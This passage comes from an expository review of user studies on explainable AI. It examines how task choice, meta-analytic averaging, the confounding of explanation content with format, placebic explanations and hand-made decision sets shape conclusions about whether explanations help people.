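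The result also depends on what researchers compare saliency maps with. When the task is to predict the AI's output, maps that ignore the AI and only mark eye-catching parts of the image are easy to beat. A score showing the AI's confidence is harder to beat. Adding maps to such a score improved performance in some studies, made no difference in others and occasionally reduced it. Studies that use different comparisons can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same maps help, and both can be correct.

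### The same instructions with different images

A comparison of tasks is more convincing when one team uses the same procedure for all of them. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did this in three experiments with six algorithms for making saliency maps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images together with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw maps while studying, but none saw them while predicting. After screening, each experiment had about 240 participants, or roughly 30 for each algorithm.

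The instructions were the same in all three experiments, but participants had to work out different things. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and participants had to discover this bias. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families by details such as veins and edges, which most laypeople would not know to look for. In the third, a network often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and participants had to work out when it would do so.

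The scores below compare each group with participants who saw no maps. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference, and 1.34 means people with maps predicted the network about a third better.

| Algorithm | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
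| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Three algorithms helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, three with the leaves and none with the foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in two experiments. The basic algorithm, called Saliency, went from joint last with the huskies to joint first with the leaves. Grad-CAM had the highest score with the huskies and the lowest with the foxes, though the differences in the fox experiment were not significant. A team could have concluded from the husky experiment alone that saliency maps work and that Grad-CAM is the best of them, or from the fox experiment alone that saliency maps are useless.

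The scores varied much more between experiments than between algorithms. All six algorithms appear in all three experiments, so we can divide the variation among the 18 scores by source. About 70% of it is between experiments and 6% is between the algorithms' averages. The remaining 24% is a mixture of chance and algorithms doing relatively better in one experiment than in another.

However, the 70% reflects more than the task, because the images and networks also changed between experiments. All six scores in an experiment also depend on the same group of about 30 people without maps. If that group happened to do unusually well, all six algorithms would look worse, which would look like an effect of the experiment. This kind of chance variation could explain some of the gap between the average scores for huskies (1.17) and foxes (0.95), but probably not most of it.

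Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed with the foxes because the highlighted parts looked much the same in both species. Knowing that the network used the ears does not help someone who cannot tell which shape of ear it associates with which fox. The fox maps were no less faithful to the network than the other maps, according to a standard automatic measure, and no more complicated. Similarity is a plausible explanation, and across the experiments the maps did help less when the highlighted parts were more alike. But there were only three sets of images, so anything else that made the foxes unusual would produce the same correlation.

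### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

All three of these experiments used forward simulation, in which participants predict the AI's output. Outside the laboratory, few people need to do this, because they can see the output and need to decide whether to believe it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results for prediction hold for decisions.

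In two experiments, participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and considered whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, came with two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised. In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and used the explanation to predict what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with explanations, 19 saw only the advice and 18 had no AI.

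In the first experiment, people correctly predicted what the AI would decide 64% of the time, whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients. In the second experiment, the choice of explanation also seemed to make no difference overall. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people made the right decision 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with a list of ingredients (p = 0.01). The first experiment alone would have suggested that designers could use either explanation.

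Opinions changed even more. Of the people who had predicted the AI's answers, 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals. Of those who had made decisions, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although it left them more exposed to its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People have to read an explanation to predict the AI from it, but people who are making a decision can accept the advice and skip the explanation. A small third study supports this. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay attention to the explanations, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction experiment had.

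The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. But they analysed the two tasks separately. Finding a significant difference in one experiment and none in the other is weaker evidence than directly testing whether the difference changed. The explanations also differed slightly, because only the versions for decisions mentioned the AI's recommendation. The experiments show that a result for forward simulation can fail to predict a result for decisions, but not how often this happens.

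The overall result also depends on the AI's error rate, which the researchers chose. When the advice was correct, people did slightly better with the list of ingredients (81% against 78%), but the difference was not significant. If people's accuracy with correct advice and with incorrect advice stayed the same at any error rate, the two explanations would produce equal overall accuracy with an AI that was wrong one time in six. The list of ingredients would produce higher accuracy with a more accurate AI, and the similar meals would with a less accurate one.

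### What an average of many studies can show

A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies and estimates how much their true effects differ. It reports this heterogeneity as τ, now measured across studies, and as I², the percentage of variation between results that is not due to the limited number of participants.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found 393 records, but only nine articles reported everything they needed. They counted each experimental condition in those articles as a study, for a total of 44. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked more broadly whether people working with an AI do better than either the person or the AI alone. They used 370 effects from 106 experiments, some with explanations and some without. Both teams measured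 effects in standard deviations of performance.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effects | Average | I² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations against AI without | 11 | 0.07 | 57% | 0.26 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations against no AI | 33 | 0.59 | 85% | 0.54 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 | 98% | 1.09 |
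| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 370 | 0.64 | 94% | 0.63 |

Only the first row measures the effect of adding an explanation, and its average of 0.07 is not significantly different from zero. A writer who cited the second row instead could report that "explainable AI improves decisions" by 0.59, though most of that improvement presumably comes from the AI's advice.

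The average in the first row is also a poor guide to what a new study will find. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in another study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, from substantial harm to substantial benefit. If all the heterogeneity came from differences between techniques, any claim about explanations in general based on a study of one technique would have a standard error of at least 0.26, however many people took part. But the 11 effects also differ in task, AI system and participants, and there are so few of them that τ is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.73.

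Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to their results. The average effect of working together, compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. They suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations and study other factors, such as the type of task and whether the person or the AI is better at it. Working together beat both the person and the AI alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but was worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

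One experiment suggests why the task might matter so much. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its advice.

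The advice to give explanations less emphasis goes further than the evidence. The comparison groups all explanations together, and a difference near zero would also appear if some explanations helped and others harmed. Whether an explanation helps might also depend on the type of AI or task, but Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect this. Their weights account for the number of participants in each experiment but not the number of items participants judged, which ranged from 15 images to 500. The meta-analysis therefore treats the items as a fixed factor, the mistake that Westfall and colleagues found in brain imaging research.

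### Why adding studies does not isolate technique

More fundamentally, techniques are not spread evenly over tasks. In Schemmer and colleagues' sample, the highlighted keywords came from an experiment on abusive comments, and the lists of ingredients came from an experiment on food. The largest benefit of explanations came from a study of diabetes that tested rules and examples, while the largest harm came from a study that tested only rules, on predictions of reoffending and income. We can't tell from the average whether the results differed because of the rules, the tasks or the people.

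Comparing average results across studies can be misleading when different techniques are tested on different tasks. Suppose that saliency maps help people by 0.1 more than counterfactuals do on every task. Suppose also that most researchers test maps on image classification, where counterfactuals would have no effect, and test counterfactuals on loan decisions, where they have an effect of 0.3. The average effect will then be about 0.1 for maps and 0.3 for counterfactuals, so counterfactuals will look better by 0.2 although they are worse by 0.1. More studies of the same sort would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

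If studies test each explanation technique only on its own task, the data can't separate the technique's effect from the task's. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and they can correct for it if enough studies test different techniques on the same task, or the same technique on several tasks. A technique's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of its presentation, because few studies vary what an explanation contains independently of how it looks.

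The most recent of these meta-analyses has more data but the same problem. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer and colleagues. The comparison between AI with and without explanations covered 7,706 participants and found only small gains from explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller.

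Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found that the type of explanation did not significantly change the effect. This may be compatible with Müller's count, even though other explanations usually beat saliency maps there. Müller counted comparisons within studies, many of them by people promoting a new technique, and most of the tasks were about the AI. Haag looked at decisions and combined different tasks within each type of explanation, which could easily hide a real difference between types. Haag's result is therefore evidence that no type is reliably better across the decisions researchers have studied, but the choice of type may still matter for a particular decision.

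### Factory workers and radiologists

Explanations have clearly helped in some realistic work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with workers at a Siemens electronics factory and one with 113 American radiologists. The factory workers looked for defects in 200 product images, a task copied from their jobs, and the radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, from 0 to 100, for how likely the image was to be normal. One of the two conditions in each experiment also included a heatmap, a coloured saliency map that marked the suspicious area. The scores were the same in both conditions, so only the heatmaps could have caused a difference.

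The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad cases people caught and the share of good cases they passed. Heatmaps raised it from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists, without slowing either group down. Nearly three-quarters of the factory workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which is unusual in this literature.

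If the groups were about equal in size, the gain was roughly 1.0 standard deviations for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Only the radiologists' gain falls within the range that Schemmer and colleagues thought plausible for a new study (−0.59 to 0.74). So an average near zero is not a reason to skip testing an explanation in a particular job.

The experiments also fit Müller's account better than the review's discouraging results for image tasks would suggest. Finding a defect or a lesion depends on knowing where to look. Müller predicted that maps might help with such tasks, but had to exclude the existing studies of them because they did not separate the benefit of the maps from that of having the AI. A heatmap also shows an inspector which part of a product to check, which fits the hypothesis that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to verify.

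But each experiment tested heatmaps in only one job, and the effects differed. With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more of the AI's correct advice and overruled more of its mistakes, 96.9% compared with 86.4% without them. The radiologists also accepted more correct advice, but they overruled fewer mistakes, 50.8% with heatmaps compared with 57.7% without. A hospital concerned mainly about the AI's mistakes therefore could not assume from the factory result that heatmaps would help.

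Results also differ between studies of doctors. In the medical study in Müller's review, heatmaps helped doctors when a disease was present and misled them when it was absent. Senoner and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their radiologists caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had heatmaps, so all of the improvement came from X-rays of healthy patients. The published averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of these without heatmaps and 77% with them.

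## Can the effect of the technique be separated from the effect of its presentation?

The heatmaps that helped the factory workers and radiologists combined a calculation, which gave each part of the image a score, and a display, which showed the scores as colours on top of the image. A printed list of the scores and their coordinates would have contained the same information, but it would probably not have helped anyone find a defect.

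Most explanation techniques have a typical format. Researchers usually show feature attributions as charts, for example, and rules as sentences. If they compare these two techniques, they also compare charts with sentences, and either difference could be responsible for the result.

### What a comparison of two groups leaves open

The *content* of an explanation is the information that the technique produces. Its *format* is the part of the presentation that determines whether people see this information as a chart, a text or something else. Suppose one group sees feature scores for a loan model in a chart and correctly predicts 60% of the model's decisions. Another group reads rules as text and predicts 70%. Two of the four possible combinations remain untested:

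| Content | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 60% | a |
| Rules | b | 70% |

If a is 60% and b is 70%, rules help in either format, so content explains the whole difference. If a is 70% and b is 60%, text helps with either content, so format explains it. If both are 60%, only the combination of rules and text helps. The results from the two original groups fit all three possibilities equally well.

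A *crossed* design tests all four combinations. The effect of content is then the average advantage of rules over scores, and the effect of format is the average advantage of text over charts:

effect of content = ½ × [(b − 60) + (70 − a)]

effect of format = ½ × [(a − 60) + (70 − b)]

The two effects add up to 10 percentage points, the difference between the original groups, whatever a and b are. A study of those two groups therefore measures only the sum of the effects. The rules could even be 20 points worse than the scores, and the study would still find the same 10-point difference if text had a 30-point advantage (a = 90%, b = 40%).

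The crossed design also shows whether the advantage of text depends on the content, which is called an *interaction*. If the interaction is large, no single number describes the effect of the content, and a result found with charts may not hold for text.

If every technique in a set of studies keeps its usual display, differences between displays contribute to τ, the standard deviation of effects across techniques. The techniques may then seem more varied than they are, or more alike if good displays compensate for poor content.

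### Cancer risks in charts and sentences

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested three of the four combinations in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They explained the predictions of QCancer, a regression tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from facts such as age, smoking and symptoms. Both techniques were feature attributions that compared the patient with a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex.

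The simpler technique, Occlusion-1, changes one feature to the healthy person's value and records how much the prediction changes:

score of feature i = predicted risk − predicted risk with feature i at its healthy value

SHAP, one of the best-known attribution techniques, calculates this kind of difference many times, setting the other features to various combinations of the patient's values and the healthy ones. It then takes a weighted average of the differences.

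One invented patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, little appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer put her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, her predicted risk would have been 30.8 percentage points lower, so that symptom's Occlusion-1 score was 30.8. The six scores on the screen added up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because each symptom raises the predicted risk more when the others are present. SHAP avoids this because its scores for all the features add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the healthy person's, but those scores are harder to put into words.

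The researchers showed SHAP scores as a chart and Occlusion-1 scores as either a chart or a list of sentences. They tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant judged two patients with the SHAP chart and two with one of the Occlusion-1 formats, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation.

| Difference in rated understanding | Public | Medical students |
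|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 in either format, compared with SHAP chart | +0.45 (p = 0.001) | +0.58 (p = 0.004) |
| Occlusion-1 chart, compared with SHAP chart | +0.04 (p = 0.847) | +0.51 (p = 0.088) |
| Occlusion-1 text, compared with SHAP chart | +0.80 (p = 0.001) | +0.67 (p = 0.008) |
| Occlusion-1 text, compared with Occlusion-1 chart | +1.06 (p = 0.030) | −0.09 (p = 0.841) |

Among the public, the simpler technique's apparent advantage in ease of understanding (first row) disappeared when both techniques used charts, and text beat a chart of the same scores by about a point. Comparing only the SHAP chart with the Occlusion-1 text would have made an effect of the format look like an effect of the technique.

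The students' results don't support the same conclusion. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text about equally, and both somewhat above the SHAP chart, as one would expect if content mattered and format did not. The difference between their ratings of the two charts was not statistically significant, but there were fewer students. The comparison of text with chart was also the least precise in the study, because nobody saw both Occlusion-1 formats. Its 95% interval among the students was −0.97 to +0.79, so text could have raised or lowered their ratings substantially.

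Trust ratings followed a different pattern. The public trusted the Occlusion-1 text significantly more than the SHAP chart, whereas the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart. Neither group's trust differed significantly between the two Occlusion-1 formats. Rago and colleagues conclude that format rather than content "is often the critical factor", but their direct evidence comes from one rating by one of the two groups.

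Those ratings may also be a poor measure of understanding. When participants had to choose the correct definition of a score from four options, they did no better with one technique than with the other. Only the students did reliably better than chance, and only for Occlusion-1. People don't always prefer text, either. Rago and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay users preferred visual explanations, although they misread them more often than text.

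### The same bar chart for every technique

Researchers can also remove the difference in format by giving every technique the same display, as Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) did in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They asked 796 crowdworkers to compare pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. For each of ten listings, participants saw the two models' predictions and errors, with a bar chart of feature importance for each model. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. The new listings were in New York, and the right answer was always the model trained on New York data rather than the one trained on Los Angeles data.

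Each participant saw scores from one of four sources: the weights of either of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso regression), SHAP applied to a black-box model, or a random number generator. The scores were always shown in bar charts of the same style. Some participants saw models that used 19 numerical features, and others saw models that used those 19 and eight more, most of them categorical, such as room type.

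| Source of the scores | Right answers, 19 features | Right answers, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |

Ridge regression came first with 19 features and last with 27, while SHAP went from third to first. The charts looked the same, so their design cannot explain why the order changed. Researchers who tested only one of the two sets of features would have recommended a technique that did badly with the other.

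But the experiment did not isolate the explanation technique, because the models also differed. The ridge and lasso charts described those regressions themselves, while the SHAP charts described other models. With 27 features, the two models behind the SHAP charts had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the new listings, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. With 19 features, the ridge models were almost equally accurate (0.448 and 0.440). Some of SHAP's success may therefore be due to the larger accuracy gap between its models, which would make the better one easier to identify.

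People who saw random scores, which carried no information, were still right 60.2% of the time with 27 features. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants ignored the chart and chose the model with the smaller error on the screen, although the instructions warned against relying on this. That strategy would have been right for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, very close to the observed 49.5% and 60.2%. The researchers did not test this, but if they are right, another part of the interface made a worthless explanation look useful.

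They also warn that details as minor as the interface's colours can distort a result. They kept the colours constant and did not measure their effect, so this warning rests on earlier visualisation research. It applies to the cancer study, where the SHAP chart showed features that reduced the risk in blue and the Occlusion-1 chart showed them in green. The instructions above the two charts also differed, so even the comparison between the charts varied more than the scores.

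### Highlighted birds and similar birds

Comparisons between feature attributions and examples are harder to control because a bar chart can display any set of scores but not a set of similar photographs. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) made a serious attempt to control one in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. They asked 274 participants to identify the species of birds in 12 photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds.

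One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw SHAP highlighting on the photograph, and a third saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data. The fourth saw those two photographs with SHAP highlighting on them.

The researchers left out the species names of the similar birds to keep the information as equal as possible. They also checked that SHAP highlighted much the same features in the similar photographs as in the original, and argued that both styles therefore pointed to roughly the same evidence.

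| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar photographs followed correct advice more often than people who saw only highlighting, but they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The two tendencies largely cancelled out. None of the explanations made people significantly better at following correct advice or resisting wrong advice than the AI's suggestion alone.

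The four groups vary whether people saw highlighting and whether they saw similar photographs, which crosses two kinds of explanation with each other, not content with format. Similar photographs show which past cases the AI treats as alike, while highlighting shows which parts of this case mattered. Two extra photographs also put more on the screen than coloured marks do, and include details that have nothing to do with the AI's decision. The combined version put the highlighting on the similar photographs, so it was not simply the sum of the other two. We can't tell whether people followed the AI because of what the examples showed about it or because a matching photograph is persuasive.

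Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully control the amount of information, and that SHAP is unlikely to represent all feature attribution methods. Morrison and colleagues declined to compare their text explanations with image examples because the two might not convey equivalent information.

A second part of the experiment measured understanding by asking participants to use the explanation to predict the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high quality, people did 33.6 points better with examples than with highlighting alone. When the AI was right and the explanation was low quality, they did 29.1 points worse with examples. But each combination used only one photograph, so either result could be due to an unusual bird.

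### Explanations with nothing in them

An *empty* or "placebic" explanation keeps the presentation and removes the information. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information because everyone uses the machine for that, 93% agreed.

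*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One version gave no explanations. Another gave empty ones, such as saying that the algorithm needed the mother's details because it required them. A third described how the algorithm used those details to calculate calories and nutrients. Typical trust ratings were about the same with empty and real explanations, and mostly higher than with none. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four of the ten people in each explanation group chose it, compared with nobody in the group without explanations.

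With only ten people per group, the researchers described these results without testing their significance. Their lasting contribution is the argument that studies should use an empty explanation as a baseline. The benefit of a real explanation has two parts:

real − none = (real − empty) + (empty − none)

The measured effect of an explanation combines the effect of its information with the effect of being given any explanation at all. To separate them, a study must also test an empty explanation, one with no information. Similarly, a study can separate the effects of content and format only if it varies them independently.

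Two experiments from late 2025 did this. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people practised choosing the best age for someone to claim a US state pension, then took a test without help. During practice, a third received no explanations. Another third received empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits. The rest received *actionable* explanations, which gave a reason they could reuse, for example that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later.

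On the test, people's answers were off by an average of 2.87 years after no explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.52 after actionable ones. The information therefore reduced the error by 0.53 years, while the presence of a text increased it by 0.18, leaving a net reduction of 0.35. Only the 0.53-year reduction was statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports that actionable explanations beat both alternatives, but on this measure their advantage over no explanation fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). That advantage was significant for the bonus payments, which rewarded answers within four years of the best age.

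People were about equally satisfied with the agent that gave actionable explanations and the one that gave empty ones, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. They did not rate the actionable explanations as significantly more helpful either, although a difference of half a point remains possible. People who did well on the test were happier with their practice, whichever explanations they had received.

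Shymanski and colleagues' other experiment taught chess tactics and had a similar outcome. Actionable explanations led to significantly better test scores than empty ones but not than no explanations, and no rating differed significantly between groups. The comparison with no explanation was also poor, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, while people without explanations could play uninterrupted.

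Neither experiment found that empty explanations satisfy people more than no explanation, although the team had predicted this both times. This does not contradict the nutrition study, because Eiband and colleagues asked about trust and understanding but not satisfaction. An empty explanation may raise trust in an app that asks for personal details without raising satisfaction with a lesson, so researchers need to measure its effect each time.

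The result also depends on what replaces the information. Random scores, which Dinu and colleagues called a "placebo explanation", are false statements about the model, whereas an empty sentence is true but useless. *Beyond Satisfaction* treats random and misleading explanations as a separate category that is generally unsuitable as a baseline. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A real explanation could therefore do better than a nonsensical one simply because the nonsensical one does harm.

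Even a comparison with a well-chosen empty explanation shows only that the information made a difference in the format the researchers used. The pension experiment shows that reasons help when people read them as sentences, but not whether they would help as a diagram or whether reasons produced by another technique would help as much.

### When the format changes the content

Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP as text. They argued that an accurate sentence about an average over many combinations of features would be too complicated for most people, and that a simplified one would not represent SHAP fairly. But in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, experts found a SHAP chart confusing, and one thought that plain text would probably be clearer to consumers.

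Researchers now use language models to write these texts. *How good is my story?* (2024) cites a pilot study in which participants preferred such narratives to SHAP charts. But some narratives add context and reasoning from the model's general knowledge, so they change the content as well as the format.

Adding text to a chart raises the same problem. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested added text with seven kinds of explanation graphic, including SHAP charts and saliency maps. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on a five-point scale, with positive effects for all seven. This is better evidence of generality than a test with one chart. But people may have liked the new information, the sentences or simply having more explanation, and a comparison with uninformative text of the same length would help distinguish these possibilities.

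Format can also change what people notice, even when the information is the same. Each line of Rago and colleagues' text compared the patient with a healthy person, for example by giving the effect of heavy smoking "relative to non-smoker". The chart printed the healthy values in grey beside the bars, so readers had to make the comparison themselves. But a bar chart shows at a glance which feature matters most. The public may have preferred the text because it was text, or because it made the comparison explicit.

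Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested every combination of three kinds of explanation for a bird classifier and four presentations, but they had to alter some of the explanations to do so. They showed mock-ups to 24 people. One presentation was static, one had a slider to hide less important parts, one displayed labels or locations when people pointed at something, and one let people edit the bird, such as by changing the colour of its wings, and see how the explanation changed. To make the slider work with a heatmap, the researchers had to replace the heatmap's range of colours with a mask that only showed or hid each area, which removed the differences in importance that the colours had shown.

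Editing the bird changed the content even more, because it could produce a new explanation for each of 64 versions of the picture. Half the participants found this overwhelming, and on average participants rated editing as containing more information than the other presentations. The effect of editing is therefore not due to presentation alone.

The pop-up labels also added information, but they left the original explanation unchanged, and participants preferred them to the static version. Changes of colour, size or position are even easier to separate from content, because they can leave every number and word intact. When the choice is between a chart and a text, or between a fixed picture and an editable one, researchers can often test the technique only together with its presentation.

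## Can hand-made explanations reveal general principles of understanding?

Since a technique is hard to separate from its presentation, some researchers have stopped comparing techniques and instead write the explanations themselves, without using an AI system. They change one property at a time, such as the number of rules. Explanations from any technique have a length, so a finding about length might apply to techniques that nobody has tested or invented yet.

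Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue for studying the properties of explanations. Comparing LIME, which gives each feature a weight, with Anchors, which gives rules, can show which one helped people more but not why, so researchers have to repeat the comparison for each new task. Results can also differ for the same task. Nofshin and colleagues cite one study in which LIME was best for counterfactual simulation and another in which a different method was.

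The earlier formula shows how much this strategy could achieve. There, u_t was the amount by which technique t is better or worse than the average technique. Part of u_t may come from a property that researchers can measure:

effect of technique t = β + c × x_t + r_t

Here x_t is how far the technique's explanations differ from the average in length, c is the effect of one unit of length, and r_t is what length doesn't account for. Suppose τ is again 0.3, and length and a few other properties account for three-quarters of the variance between techniques. The standard deviation of r_t is then 0.15. Researchers who knew β and the effects of these properties exactly could predict the effect of an untested technique with a standard error of 0.15 instead of 0.30.

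But c has to be about the same for every kind of explanation. If reading an extra line in a list of rules takes much more effort than reading an extra bar in a chart, a value of c from one will give wrong predictions for the other.

### Meals and medicines for aliens

A group at Harvard and Google tried this strategy in two rounds of experiments. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 crowdworkers for one task. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, recruited another 900 for three tasks.

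All the explanations were *decision sets*, which are lists of rules that each state what follows from certain conditions. This is a short one in the style of the experiments:

checking the news or coughing → windy

weekend and windy → fruit and grains

snowing or laughing → dairy or vegetables

According to these rules, an alien who coughs at the weekend wants fruit and grains. The first rule defines a new concept, "windy", which the second rule uses. The researchers call such a concept a *cognitive chunk*. Participants also had a dictionary that listed, for example, bagels, rice and pasta as grains.

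Participants read that a machine learning system had worked out each alien's food preferences, but the researchers had written the rules themselves to resemble those a learning algorithm might produce. They used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and each question was about a different alien. In a second version, symptoms replaced the settings, and invented drugs, such as the antibiotics Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin, replaced the food. The researchers meant the recipes to feel like low-risk decisions and the medicines like high-risk ones.

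Narayanan and colleagues used only a verification task, in which participants checked whether a recommendation fitted the rules, as strawberries and rice did for the coughing alien. Lage and colleagues added a forward simulation task, in which participants chose the food themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which they judged whether changing one observation would change the answer. For example, if "coughing" became "snowing", strawberries and rice would no longer satisfy the alien. The rules stayed on the screen throughout.

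Each participant took part in one experiment, which varied one kind of complexity. In the size experiment, Lage and colleagues used decision sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output. In the new-concepts experiment, they introduced 1, 3 or 5 concepts. Each participant in that experiment saw some decision sets that named the concepts, such as "windy", and others that replaced each name with its definition, such as "checking the news or coughing". In the repetition experiment, the conditions that applied to the alien appeared in the rules between 2 and 5 times.

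### Six seconds per concept

Lage and colleagues analysed 367 of their 900 participants, and Narayanan and colleagues analysed 452 of their 600. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. A dagger marks effects that were significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Change to the decision set | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines |
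|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8† | +3.3† | +1.0 | +1.2† |
| One more term in the output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4† |
| One more new concept | +8.4† | +4.6† | +5.9† | +6.0† |
| Concepts left unnamed | −15.3† | −11.8† | −7.9† | −13.0† |
| One more repetition | +2.4† | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

(The text of the 2019 paper places the significant effects of size in the recipe version, but its table shows them in the medical one.)

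In the 2019 study, each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took in both versions, so explanations with five concepts took about 24 seconds longer than those with one. Each extra line added only about a second, and repeated terms had no significant effect. People's difficulty ratings mostly followed the same pattern.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy in the 2019 study. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to prioritise accuracy over speed, so people slowed down on harder questions. Time limits greatly reduced accuracy in pilot studies, so the result doesn't show that complicated explanations are harmless when people are in a hurry.

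The researchers expected names to save time, since a name replaces a long condition with one word, but people were 8 to 15 seconds faster without them. A reader has to find both the line that defines a named concept and the line that uses it, when everything would otherwise be on one line. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether this changes when a concept is familiar or appears more often. Each named concept appeared only twice in their decision sets, so people had little chance to benefit from learning it.

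This result shows why hand-made explanations are useful. Two real techniques would rarely differ only in whether they name their concepts, so comparing them would have been unlikely to reveal the effect.

Lage and colleagues also found that results agreed between the recipe and medicine versions. In 21 cases, a factor had a significant effect in at least one version. In 19 of these, the whole 95% interval was on the same side of zero in both versions. In the other two, the result was inconclusive in one version. The researchers took this as a sign that general design principles may exist.

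According to the published tables, however, 13 of these 21 effects are differences between tasks, such as counterfactual questions taking longer than simulation. Only the other eight are about the explanations themselves, the decision sets, and all eight agreed between versions. They amount to four findings (about lines, output terms, concepts and names), each measured once by time and once by rated difficulty. The agreement makes it unlikely that these four findings were due to who happened to take part.

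### Sixteen sets of rules

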